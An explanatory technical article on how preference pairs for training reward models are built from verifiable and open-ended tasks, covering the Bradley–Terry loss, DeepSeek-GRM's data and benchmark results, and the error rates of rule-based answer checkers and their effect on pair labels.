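# How preference data for reward models is built from checkable and open-ended tasks

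## What does a reward model learn from?

A reward model is a program that takes a request and an answer and rates how good the answer is, usually with a number. It is almost always a language model adapted to grading. Developers use it to train other language models by reinforcement learning. The model in training writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. When the scores are based on people's judgements, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces RLHF's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning.

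*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists two uses for reward models besides training: selecting the texts on which to fine-tune a model, and ranking several candidate answers when a user asks a question, so that the user gets the best one.

Some tasks can be scored with a hand-written formula, which is simpler than training a reward model, but most requests cannot. A helpful answer should be accurate, relevant, polite, honest about uncertainty, and as brief or detailed as the case requires. Bista (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that a rule cannot easily capture all of that. But people can often tell which of two answers is better, so developers collect these judgements, train a reward model to reproduce them, and use it to score answers that nobody has graded. Errors in the judgements can pass into the reward model, and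 then into any model trained with it.

### One training example

Suppose a user requests a short note asking a neighbour to keep a dog quiet at night. One response reads, "Hello! Your dog has been barking past midnight this week. Could you bring him in by eleven?" The other reads, "Control your dog or I'm calling the police." An annotator picks the polite one. The request, the two responses and the annotator's choice make a preference pair. The preferred response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected", even when both are poor.

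Suppose the request is to work out 15% of 80. A response that ends in 12 is right, and we can tell without comparing it to another response. The training example is the request, the response and the label 1. A response that ends in 8.5 gets the label 0. These are called single-response labels.

Pairs are common because, as Bista notes, people often find it easier and more reliable to compare two answers than to give one an absolute score, since annotators calibrate a scale from 1 to 7 differently. But a bare pair doesn't record *how much* better the chosen response was. The threatening note and a slightly clumsy but friendly one would both be labeled "rejected".

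### From choices to scores

To train on pairs, developers need a link between scores and choices. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, from wines to sports teams. (Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s, and the Elo ratings of chess players are a version of it.) The probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one depends only on the difference between their scores:

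P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(score of chosen − score of rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the model to make the loss, −log P, as small as possible on average over all the pairs. A few values show how this behaves:

| Score gap (chosen − rejected) | P(chosen beats rejected) | Loss | Push on the gap (1 − P) |
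|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.127 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.02 |

With a gap of 2, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 88%, and the loss is only 0.127. The last column is the steepness of the loss at each gap, which sets how strongly a training step pushes the two scores apart. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have very little effect on training.

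A wrong label can therefore affect the model more than a correct one. If the model ranks a pair correctly with a gap of 2 and the label is swapped by mistake, the gap becomes −2. The push grows from 0.12 to 0.88, about seven times as large, and is now in the wrong direction. A few percent of wrong labels can thus do more harm than the percentage suggests, at least to a model that was otherwise ranking those pairs correctly.

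The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probability or the loss. Scores of 5 and 3, for example, give the same results as 105 and 103. A Bradley–Terry score therefore has no natural zero, and a score of 4 on its own does not mean that an answer is good. The loss also doesn't determine how scores compare across requests, because both responses in a pair answer the same request and any offset specific to that request cancels out. By contrast, a label of 1 or 0 on a single response records whether that response is right.

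### A number or a written judgement

The classic reward model is a scalar one, which outputs only a number. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which introduces a dataset of human preferences, describes a typical example that adds a small layer to a finished chat model (Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct). The layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into one score.

A generative reward model writes a critique, meaning a judgement in words, and a program extracts the score or verdict from the end of the text. A semi-scalar model is a hybrid that writes a critique but gets its score from a numerical layer, as a scalar model does.

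The same preference pair can train a scalar or a generative reward model, but it supervises different things in each. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) factors the probability of a generative model's output into the probability of the critique and the probability of the verdict given the critique. A plain preference label directly supervises only the verdict. Developers hope that critiques that lead to correct verdicts will mostly be sound, but the label doesn't guarantee this. To supervise the critique itself, they need extra data about the critiques.

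Reward models also differ in whether they score one response or compare two. A scalar Bradley–Terry model trains on pairs but scores each response separately. A pairwise judge takes two responses and outputs which is better, so it cannot rate a single response. Both scalar and generative models can be designed for either task.

An example from the paper that introduced DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model, shows how its output differs from a scalar model's. A student asks for an expansive review for a behavioural neuroscience exam, with analogies or metaphors. Two long responses both comply, and the benchmark label prefers the second. A scalar model scored them 0.4665 and 0.3209. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gives the first response a 54% chance of being preferred, so the model slightly favoured the wrong response, and nothing in the scores explains why. DeepSeek-GRM wrote down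 four weighted criteria (depth of the analogies and coverage of the material at 30% each, clarity and appeal at 20% each), found the second response stronger on analogies, and scored the responses 8 and 9. This case was chosen to show DeepSeek-GRM at its best, so it illustrates the difference in output but isn't evidence that either model is more accurate.

### Tasks with and without a right answer

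The source of the label depends on the task. A verifiable task has a result that a program can check, such as a final answer in mathematics, code that must pass tests, or a response that must have exactly three paragraphs. An open-ended task, such as advice or creative writing, has no single right answer, so a person or a model has to judge the responses.

Training a reward model on verifiable tasks can be useful even though a program can already check the answers. The program needs a known answer, and the reward model may later have to judge problems for which nobody has supplied one.

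Labels for open-ended tasks are easier to dispute. In another test case from the DeepSeek-GRM paper, a user complains that the real-time cryptocurrency prices in an earlier reply were wrong. One response admits to having no access to live prices and explains where to look. The other gives a new list of prices without saying where they come from. The benchmark labels the second response as better, but DeepSeek-GRM rated the first higher. The paper counts this as an error by the model, though a reader could reasonably agree with the model's rating.

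### DeepSeek-GRM and its data

In April 2025, Liu, Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek presented the reward model DeepSeek-GRM in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. They built the main version on Gemma-2-27B, an open 27-billion-parameter model from Google. DeepSeek-GRM first writes its own criteria for each request. It then compares the responses in a critique and gives each one a whole-number score from 1 to 10. The same format works for one response, two or many.

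In the first of two training stages, fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate finished texts. The training set contains 186,000 critiques and about 1.07 million items of general instruction data from DeepSeek's in-house collections. DeepSeek-V2.5, an older and larger model, wrote the critiques, sometimes with the right verdict in its prompt. Liu and colleagues kept only critiques whose scores agreed with the label. When the prompt didn't include the verdict, they also removed items that DeepSeek-V2.5 judged correctly in all three attempts, because these were too easy. About 85% of the fine-tuning items are therefore ordinary instruction data, and only the rest teach the model the format and habit of judging.

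The second stage is reinforcement learning on 237K items, in which the model writes its own critiques and a rule compares the resulting scores with the label. With two or more responses, the reward is +1 if the best response scores strictly higher than every other, and −1 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure. With a single response, the prompt asks for a score of 0 or 1, and the reward is +1 only if that score equals the label. The size of the gap between scores doesn't affect the reward. Scores of 9 and 8 get the same reward as 10 and 1, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the margin widens.

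The critiques and the reinforcement learning items draw on the same labelled collections. Some are internal to DeepSeek, and Liu and colleagues do not say how much each collection contributes. Five are public:

- MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems with reference solutions.
- UltraFeedback, a large collection of responses to varied requests, with ratings from a language model.
- OffsetBias, pairs that target known biases of automatic judges, such as favouring the longer answer.
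- Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a selection of roughly 80,000 pairs from other public datasets.
- HelpSteer2-Preference, pairs that human annotators compared, with a note of how strong each preference was.

Each of these sources was labeled in a different way. For example, a program matched final answers in one, while people read both responses in another. DeepSeek-GRM is a useful example because it combines these sources and the paper documents them in detail, even though newer models have long surpassed its base model.

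### The tests

Researchers compare reward models on benchmarks, which are collections of labelled responses kept apart from the training data. The usual score is the percentage of cases in which the model picks the better response, so guessing between two responses gives 50. ReaLMistake instead uses ROC-AUC, the percentage chance that the model scores a random sound response above a random faulty one. Guessing also gives 50 on this measure. The table briefly describes each relevant benchmark and lists the results that Liu and colleagues report for DeepSeek-GRM and for DeepSeek-BTRM, a scalar Bradley–Terry model that they trained on the same base for comparison.

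| Test | What it contains | DeepSeek-BTRM (scalar) | DeepSeek-GRM (generative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Pairs on chat, reasoning and safety | 81.7 | 86.0 |
| PPE Preference | Pairs with crowdsourced human preferences | 68.3 | 64.7 |
| PPE Correctness | Right and wrong responses to verifiable tasks | 66.7 | 59.8 |
| RMB | Pairs and longer lists on helpfulness and harmlessness | 57.9 | 69.0 |
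| ReaLMistake | Single responses, some with errors | 69.3 | 72.2 |
| RM-Bench | Pairs with subtle errors and varied style, to test whether style misleads the model | – | – |
| JudgeBench | Hard pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, one response objectively right | – | – |

The comparison is about as fair as such comparisons get, because the two models share nearly all their preference labels. The scalar model was trained on the items from the reinforcement learning stage, without the single-response labels. The two models' averages over the first four tests are close, at 68.6 and 69.9, but the scalar model leads by 7 points on PPE Correctness and trails by 11 on RMB. Nearly the same labels produced models with quite different strengths, so a result about a kind of data in one design may not hold in the other.

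A generative model can also write many different critiques of the same responses, whereas a scalar model returns the same number every time. When Liu and colleagues added up the scores from 32 critiques, the average over the four tests rose from 69.9 to 71.0, but this took considerable computation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* later used a similar reinforcement learning method for its own generative models. A first attempt with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct failed, and the method worked only when training started from a model that already reasoned at length before answering.

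Most of DeepSeek-GRM's errors on verifiable tasks seem to occur because it lacks the correct answer. When Liu and colleagues put the reference answer into the prompt, the model's score on PPE Correctness rose from 59.8 to 91.6.

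## How does a known answer become a preference pair?

Developers can use reference answers to label a reward model's training data, even though the model will rarely have those answers when it is in use. They have a language model attempt a problem several times. A program then marks each attempt right or wrong, so nobody has to read the responses, and the developers pair right attempts with wrong ones.

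The labelling step goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021), which presented GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level problems. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the 7,500 training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labelled every solution by its final answer alone. They then trained a "verifier", an early reward model for mathematics, on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. Using it to pick the best of 100 new solutions improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. They didn't pair the solutions. Pairing takes one more step and lets mathematics problems go into the same training set as human preferences.

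### From problem to label

Take this problem: "You toss a fair coin three times. What is the probability of at least two heads?" The reference answer is 1/2. Suppose a model makes eight attempts:

| Response | Final answer as written | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `\frac{1}{2}` | 0.5 | right |
| 2 | `0.5` | 0.5 | right |
| 3 | `1/2` | 0.5 | right |
| 4 | `4/8` | 0.5 | right |
| 5 | `2/4` | 0.5 | right |
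| 6 | `3/8` | 0.375 | wrong |
| 7 | `0.375` | 0.375 | wrong |
| 8 | `1/4` | 0.25 | wrong |

This works only for problems with a short answer that a program can recognise. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) applies this strictly, dropping proofs, questions with several parts, and any problem whose answer isn't a single numeric expression. The listed answer also has to be correct. To prepare training problems for the reasoning model Skywork-OR1, He, Liu and colleagues (*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, 2025) drew mainly on NuminaMath-1.5, a collection of 896,000 problems. They extracted the answer again from each written solution and kept a problem only if the result matched the listed answer. After further cleaning, they had about 105,000 mathematics problems.

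Some of these problems were still broken. One read only "Which number is greater than 0.7", with no options to choose from, yet a model had given the listed answer at least once in 16 attempts. He and colleagues suspect the models had trained on similar examples or such answers were easy to guess. The researchers had two language models vote on whether each problem was clear and complete, which removed another 1,000 to 2,000.

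The next step is to sample the responses, with some randomness so that they differ, and find the final answer in each. To find the final answer, *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) uses a program that looks first for a boxed answer (mathematical models usually put their result in the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`), then for phrases such as "the answer is". If these fail, it takes the last number in the text.

The program then has to check whether two expressions are equivalent. A plain text comparison with "1/2" would reject four of the five correct responses in the table. Normalisation removes formatting differences, such as spaces or a dollar sign, and the program can then choose a comparison that suits the answer. Li and Zhu's program compares numbers with a small tolerance, which is enough for all eight cases here. For symbolic expressions it uses mathematical software where it can, since (x + 1)² and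 x² + 2x + 1 are equal but have no single numeric value. For the rest it compares the normalised text, which is enough for an answer like "Tuesday". When the program cannot confirm that an answer is right, a language model checks it against the reference answer. This changed about 3% of Li and Zhu's labels.

Many developers use an existing checker. He and colleagues compared five for mathematics. One lost the exponent when it read a², and another sometimes stalled. Two more made too many errors in both directions. They settled on Math-Verify, an open-source library that parses mathematical answers and tests whether they are equivalent, and they apply it in this order:

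1. Extract the answer that follows the model's reasoning.
2. Parse it with Math-Verify and convert the result to a string.
3. If the string is identical to the reference answer, accept the response.
4. Otherwise, put the reference answer inside `\boxed{}` and let Math-Verify test the two for equivalence.

If the reference answer is `\frac{1}{2}` and the response ends in 0.5, step 3 fails, but step 4 should accept the response. According to He and colleagues, the box in step 4 is crucial because parsing the bare reference answer can change the expression. Math-Verify can still go wrong on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers. Skywork-OR1 learned directly from the right-or-wrong labels, without pairs or a reward model, but the same check also works for building preference pairs.

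### From labels to pairs

With five right responses and three wrong ones, the coin problem gives 5 × 3 = 15 preference pairs. The other 13 of the 28 possible pairs contain two right responses or two wrong ones, so the check gives no reason to prefer either response.

If all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, the product is zero and the problem gives no pairs. This happens often. He et al. had a 7-billion-parameter model (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) attempt each mathematics problem 16 times. It never solved 21.4% of the problems and solved 32.4% every time, leaving 46.2% that could give pairs. For the 32-billion-parameter version, only 37.3% were left, mostly because it solved more of the problems every time. So a collection of problems yields fewer pairs as the response generator improves, and builders need harder problems.

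More attempts at a problem make a pair more likely. If the generator solves a problem with probability p, n independent attempts include both a right and a wrong response with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a problem it solves 90% of the time, this is 57% with 8 attempts and over 99% with 64. The attempts also need to vary. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned their generator for only two passes over the data because its solutions became too similar after that.

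Another option is to use a weak and a strong generator together, which makes it more likely that a problem gets both a right and a wrong response. But the right responses will then come disproportionately from the stronger model, so the reward model could learn to recognise that model's style instead of learning what makes an answer correct.

Builders usually keep only a few of the possible pairs. The 15 pairs in the example contain just eight different responses, and each wrong response appears in five pairs, so most of the pairs add little new information. Keeping them all would also give too much weight to problems of medium difficulty. With 16 responses, a problem that the generator solves 8 times gives 64 pairs, while one that it solves 15 times gives only 15. For some reward models, each extra pair also takes substantial computation. A scalar model can score the eight responses once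 and reuse the scores for all 15 pairs, but a generative model that compares two responses has to write a new judgement for each pair.

Li and Zhu do use every right–wrong pair. This takes little compute because their scalar reward model is very small and takes the generator's internal states as input instead of its text. They average the loss over all the pairs from a problem so that each problem has the same total weight.

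They also tested whether training on pairs works better than training directly on the right-or-wrong labels. They trained the same model on the same responses in three ways and had it choose the best of eight solutions. On GSM8K, the model chose a correct solution 85.9% of the time after training on pairs and 83.9% after training on single labels. A third method, which needs a complete ranking and so must order the right responses arbitrarily, reached 84.6%. On MATH-500, a harder test, the three results were within 0.4 points, less than the variation between training runs. Pairs seem to be slightly better for choosing among answers to the same problem, at least with this unusual model.

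### Pipelines in practice

Liu and colleagues followed this procedure for DeepSeek-GRM. They sampled responses to the problems in MATH, used a rule to check the final answers against the known ones, and made pairs. They don't name the model that wrote the responses or give the number of pairs. From the reinforcement learning data, they also removed every item that a smaller model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, judged correctly in all three attempts. This filter can remove a pair that is easy to judge even if the problem is hard to solve.

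*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) introduces a generative model that reasons at length before choosing between two responses. About 180,000 of the paper's 420,000 preference pairs come from questions with known answers. Two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote several responses to each question, and a rule-based checker marked them right or wrong. If a question had both right and wrong responses, one of each went into the data as a pair. The intermediate thinking was first removed from every response, so the reward model compares only the final write-ups. The paper lists these pairs in the training mixture for its 32-billion-parameter model but not for its 7-billion-parameter one.

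Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) worked on a smaller scale in *S2J*. Their generative reward model has to solve the problem itself before it judges the responses. For knowledge questions, they made pairs from WebInstruct-verified, a collection of questions with checkable answers, and used two sizes of Qwen2.5 to generate the responses. They took their mathematics pairs from an existing dataset.

| Source | Problems | Response generator | Size |
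|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | MATH | Not named | Not given |
| *Reward Reasoning Model* | WebInstruct-verified, Skywork-OR1, Big-Math-RL, DAPO-Math | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B and 7B | About 180,000 pairs |
| Sun and colleagues | WebInstruct-verified | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7B and 32B | Part of a 20,000-item set |
| *Calibrated Reasoning* | Mathematics, mainly NuminaMath | Qwen3-8B | 3,634 pairs of responses from 628 questions |
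| Li and Zhu | GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME, OlympiadBench | Qwen3, 1.7B to 14B | 64 responses to each of 820 training problems, per generator |

The datasets differ greatly in size, but size alone is a poor guide to how well a model performs. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the S2J model, trained on 20,000 items of all kinds, averaged 72.7 on four reward model benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model, trained on several times as much data, averaged 68.4. The two models also differ in training method, so the comparison doesn't show that the smaller dataset is better.

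### Code and checkable instructions

For programming problems, unit tests take the place of the reference answer. Each test runs the program on an input and checks the output. Because a program can pass some tests and fail others, dataset builders have to decide what counts as correct.

Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *ACECODER*, use the pass rate, the share of tests that a program passes. They sampled 16 programs for each question and kept a pair only if it met three conditions:

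- The chosen program passes more than 80% of the tests.
- Its pass rate is more than 40 percentage points above that of the rejected program.
- The rejected program passes at least one test.

The pass rates must differ by a minimum gap because a small difference may mean nothing. The last condition excludes programs that fail every test because of a small syntax error or a missing software package. Just over half of the questions (46,618 of 87,149) produced pairs that met the conditions. They produced about 307,000 pairs in total, an average of between six and seven each.

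Models produced the "known answer" in this dataset. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question and proposed around 20 tests. A stronger coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, then wrote a solution, and Zeng and colleagues deleted every test that this solution failed. This removes many incorrect tests, but a wrong solution can also remove good tests and keep bad ones.

In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a stricter rule, counting a program as right if it passes every test and wrong otherwise. They collected programs from a model during reinforcement learning, so the quality varied widely, and added programs written for a different problem as extra rejected responses. To test the strict rule, they trained a second reward model that accepted any program with a pass rate above 70%, then trained a coding model with each reward model. The coding model trained with the strict version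 averaged 38.6 on four coding benchmarks, compared with 37.9 for the looser one. But the looser version did better on two of the four, and its lower average comes mostly from one benchmark, MBPP. When the reward models were used to choose the best of eight programs, the strict version led on all four benchmarks, by less than a point each time. The evidence for the strict rule is weak, and it comes from problems with unusually well-checked tests.

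Tests can mark a correct program wrong when several outputs are valid for the same input, a limitation He and colleagues note in their own test system.

The same method works for instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required number of paragraphs. A response that meets the constraint is labeled chosen, and one that breaks it is labeled rejected. The benchmark PPE Correctness includes such pairs from IFEval, a set of instructions with checkable constraints, as well as pairs from coding problems.

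But the check covers only the constraint. Suppose the user who wanted a note about the barking dog had asked for a single sentence. "Control your dog or I'm calling the police" is one sentence, and the polite note is three. A program that counts sentences would label the threat as chosen.

### What the label leaves out

Mathematics pairs have a similar gap, because the label depends only on the final answer. Suppose response 5 in the coin example reasoned that there can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 heads and that two of these four cases count, so the probability is 2/4. The four cases are not equally likely, so the answer is right by luck. Suppose response 6 correctly listed all eight sequences of heads and tails but forgot to count the one with three heads, and answered 3/8. When these two form a pair, the chosen response has the worse reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some of their solutions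 reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning and so got the wrong label.

The pairs also don't show which correct response is best. A clear explanation and a bare "1/2" are both labeled correct, so they are never paired with each other. Training a reward model only on such data doesn't directly teach it to score the explanation higher.

A reward model may even learn a preference that nobody intended. If wrong solutions tend to be longer, it can easily fit the labels by preferring shorter responses. Li and Zhu compared several simple rules with their trained reward model. On GSM8K, with solutions from a 4-billion-parameter generator, always picking the shortest solution gave a correct answer 92.2% of the time, against 92.6% for the reward model. The gap is small partly because they chose the best simple rule for each test after seeing the results, and because this generator is right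 most of the time anyway. Still, high accuracy on such a test doesn't prove that a reward model has learned to check the mathematics.

Some builders add pairs for qualities that a correctness check misses. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), which builds data for tuning a coding model directly, has one set of pairs that contrasts vulnerable programs with safe variants and another that contrasts the most and least efficient solutions to each problem. *Themis* (2026) trains code reward models on more than 350,000 preferences across five criteria, which cover style as well as whether the code works. Many of these pairs come from single-purpose changes that programmers made to real software.

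Another approach is to rank the criteria. When the supplied documents contain the answer to a legal question, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares responses on four criteria in order: whether they attempt an answer, whether the documents support it, whether it is correct, and whether it is complete. The first criterion on which two responses differ decides the pair, so a complete answer can beat an incomplete one even when both are correct. If the documents don't contain the answer, the only criterion is whether the response declines to give one. Even with these extra criteria, most comparisons ended in ties, and only 1,220 of 3,600 became preference pairs.

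## How often is the answer check wrong, and what does that do to the pairs?

An answer checker can reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). Its recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. On ordinary mathematics problems, rule-based checkers have nearly perfect precision but lower recall, so most of their mistakes put correct responses among the rejected ones.

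### Error rates of rule-based checkers

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected several models' responses to 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets. They used GPT-4o to label whether each response matched the reference answer, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. Huang and colleagues then ran three rule-based checkers on the responses of one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They repeated the test on WebInstruct-verified, whose questions also cover fields such as physics and finance.

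| Checker | Precision, mathematics | Recall, mathematics (average) | Precision, general science | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.99–1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.47 |

VERL's checker mostly compares text, while the other two parse the mathematics. Parsing can still miss a correct answer, as in one problem about an angle where the check rejected 45° when the reference answer was π/4. Recall was also lower for stronger generators, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers. The newest generators in this test date from 2025, so recall may be lower still for current ones.

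Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), who built WebInstruct-verified, report an even lower figure in *General-Reasoner*. Of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct, Math-Verify accepted only 22.2%. In one of their examples, the reference answer is 4.9 J and the response gives 4.9 N·m, which is the same energy. Some of the disagreement may come from Gemini's mistakes. Still, both results are reason for caution about pairs built from such questions, and the Reward Reasoning Model's training data includes pairs from WebInstruct-verified that a rule-based checker labelled.

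In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined only responses that a checker had rejected. A 7-billion-parameter model answered each of the more than 250,000 problems in Big-Math-RL-Verified four times. Prime Verifier, another rule-based checker, rejected 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. Two language models re-examined these, and both judged the same 87,000 (38.5%) to be correct. Xu and colleagues reviewed 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake.

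This figure is a share of the rejected responses, not of all the model's responses, as the paper's abstract says. If Prime Verifier accepted most of the other responses, out of about a million in total, its recall was around 0.9, which fits Huang and colleagues' results. The most common cause of the errors was ordinary language in the response or the reference answer, followed by formatting and then by differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

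### Settings and wrong reference answers

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, attributes many errors to how developers configure the checker. The clearest evidence it cites is an audit, *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026). Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so every rejection is an error. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites.

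Two of the four were settings of the same library, Math-Verify, and they disagreed on 49.9% of cases. With the default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Even a full stop after the answer could cause one. Real responses contain these variations less often than Xin's test does, so the percentages don't estimate recall in practice. But if a dataset builder reports only the library's name, others don't have enough information to reproduce the labels.

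Xin also found that one checker's false positives depended on the size of the number. The checker allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more (such as 10,001 for 10,000), and no such answers when the reference was smaller.

The reference answer itself can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, have errors. In another study they cover, researchers collected a model's "wrong" answers to use as deliberately bad labels, but 16.4% of these were correct. They had been marked wrong because the reference was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

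When the reference answer to a math problem is wrong, an accurate checker rejects every correct response. The problem can then produce pairs only if some response matches the wrong reference, and the chosen response in every such pair is wrong. Often no response matches, so the pairing step removes some of these problems.

### How many pairs are affected

Suppose a model writes 100 responses, of which 60 are correct, and the checker has a recall of 0.9 and never accepts a wrong answer. It accepts 54 of the correct responses and rejects the other 6, along with all 40 wrong ones. The "rejected" pool then has 46 responses, and 6 of them, or 13%, are correct. In general, if p is the share of correct responses and R is the recall:

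Correct share of the "rejected" pool = p(1 − R) / (p(1 − R) + 1 − p)

| Share of responses that are correct | Recall 0.95 | Recall 0.9 | Recall 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| 60% | 7% | 13% | 43% |
| 90% | 31% | 47% | 82% |

False negatives make up the largest share of the rejected pool when the generator does well, because few of its responses are truly wrong. If 90% of the responses are correct and the check accepts 90% of those (a recall of 0.9), nearly half of the rejected responses would be correct. This is another reason for builders to prefer problems that their generator often gets wrong.

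The 38.5% from Xu and colleagues measures this share directly. Huang and colleagues' data allow a rougher estimate. A baseline in their study accepted responses at random from those Math-Verify had rejected, and an average of 17% of the accepted responses were correct across the four datasets.

If the checker's errors are independent, the formula also gives the share of a problem's pairs in which both responses are correct. In the coin problem, for example, a plain text comparison accepts only one of the correct responses. This gives seven pairs, and in four of them the rejected response is also correct.

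However, errors are usually not independent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups, each with eight responses to one problem. The correlation between checker errors within a group was 0.53. A correlation of 0 would mean that errors fall at random, and 1 would mean that the checker is either right on all eight responses or wrong on all eight. Part of the correlation may exist because some problems are harder than others. But responses from the same model to the same problem also tend to have the same form, so a checker that cannot parse one may not be able to parse the rest.

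If the checker rejects every correct response to a problem, there is no chosen response, so the problem gives no pairs. For a given average recall, this clustering therefore tends to produce fewer bad pairs than the formula predicts, but it loses more problems. Xu and colleagues observed such losses while training a model by reinforcement learning. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct response to about 50% of the problems, whereas language models that re-examined the responses found none for only 35%. Someone building preference pairs with Prime Verifier would have lost the additional 15% or so, which are likely to be problems with more complicated answers.

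### What a reward model learns from a mislabelled tie

A pair with two correct responses is a tie, and builders who know this can drop it, as in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. If the check wrongly marks one of the responses incorrect (a false negative), the tie enters the data as a preference for the other response.

Mislabelled ties have a disproportionate influence on a Bradley–Terry model. When the model correctly scores the two responses equally, it still gets a push of 0.50, compared with 0.12 for a genuine pair that it already ranks correctly with a reward gap of 2. If 13% of the pairs are mislabelled ties and the rest are genuine pairs of this kind, the ties account for about 39% of the total push.

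In these ties, the chosen response is always the one whose answer the checker could read, so the reward model can reduce its loss by giving higher scores to a particular format. If the labels were random, their effects on the model would largely cancel out. Ordinary language was the most common cause of false negatives in Xu and colleagues' audit, so a model trained on such pairs might learn to prefer a bare formula to the same answer in words.

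The reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-GRM has a similar weakness. Its rule counts equal scores as a failure, so when one of two equally good responses is mislabelled as better, the rule penalises the model for correctly scoring them the same.

Filtering for difficulty can make this worse. Liu and colleagues' filter removes a pair only if a smaller model agrees with its label three times in a row. If that model picks at random on ties, it would agree all three times in only one case in eight, so about 88% of mislabelled ties would survive. Easy genuine pairs would mostly be removed, so the remaining data would have a higher share of bad labels than the original set. Liu and colleagues don't report a check for this, but the effect is probably small for them because the better checkers have a recall of about 0.95 on MATH.

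### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A correct final answer can also come from faulty reasoning, as in the coin response that counted four unequal cases. Gupta and Joshi point out that whether this is a checker error depends on what the label is for. The label is right if it records only whether the final answer is correct, but it is a false positive if it is meant to teach a reward model to recognise sound reasoning. Better answer matching won't remove this kind of false positive.

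The risk is greatest when answers are easy to guess. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a set of problems and guesses on the rest. With four options per question, it guesses right on another 15% of the set, so 27% of its accepted responses are lucky guesses. With true-or-false questions, the share is 43%. If the answer is an unusual number or a long expression, the share is close to zero.

Multiple-choice options also let a model work backwards from the answer. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) found that removing the options from a set of mathematics and engineering questions lowered models' scores by 10–20%. Some builders therefore drop true-or-false questions and rewrite multiple-choice ones as open questions.

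The preferred response can also be correct but poorly explained. Suppose one response to the coin problem is a jumble of symbols that ends in a boxed 1/2, and another explains every step clearly but makes a slip at the end. The checker chooses the jumble. That is reasonable if correctness matters most, but a general reward model also has to score requests where the explanation matters, and this pair can teach it to ignore clarity. If the clear response had instead ended correctly with "one chance in two" and the checker had marked it wrong, this false negative would teach the model to prefer a response that is less clear and no more correct.

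Programming tests tend to accept wrong programs more often than they reject correct ones, because they may not cover the input on which a program fails. According to Gupta and Joshi, 15.3% of the programs that base models wrote for the benchmark MBPP passed its original tests but failed an extended set. On inspection, only about half of such programs were actually wrong. So in code datasets, a mislabeled response is more often the chosen one than the rejected one, unless a language model wrote the tests, because such tests can also reject correct programs.

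### Using a language model as the checker

A language model can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle. Because rule-based checkers are rarely wrong when they accept a mathematics answer, many developers use a model only to recheck the answers they reject. Xu and colleagues' TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, works this way. It takes the problem, the reference answer and the model's answer as input, and outputs "True" or "False". In reinforcement learning it added about 6% to the training cost. Ma and colleagues trained a checker of the same size that reasons before it gives a verdict. It accepted 78.7% of the 50,000 answers that Gemini had judged correct, while Math-Verify accepted 22.2%. This comparison favours their checker, because it was trained on Gemini's verdicts. The sample also has no wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often either checker accepts them.

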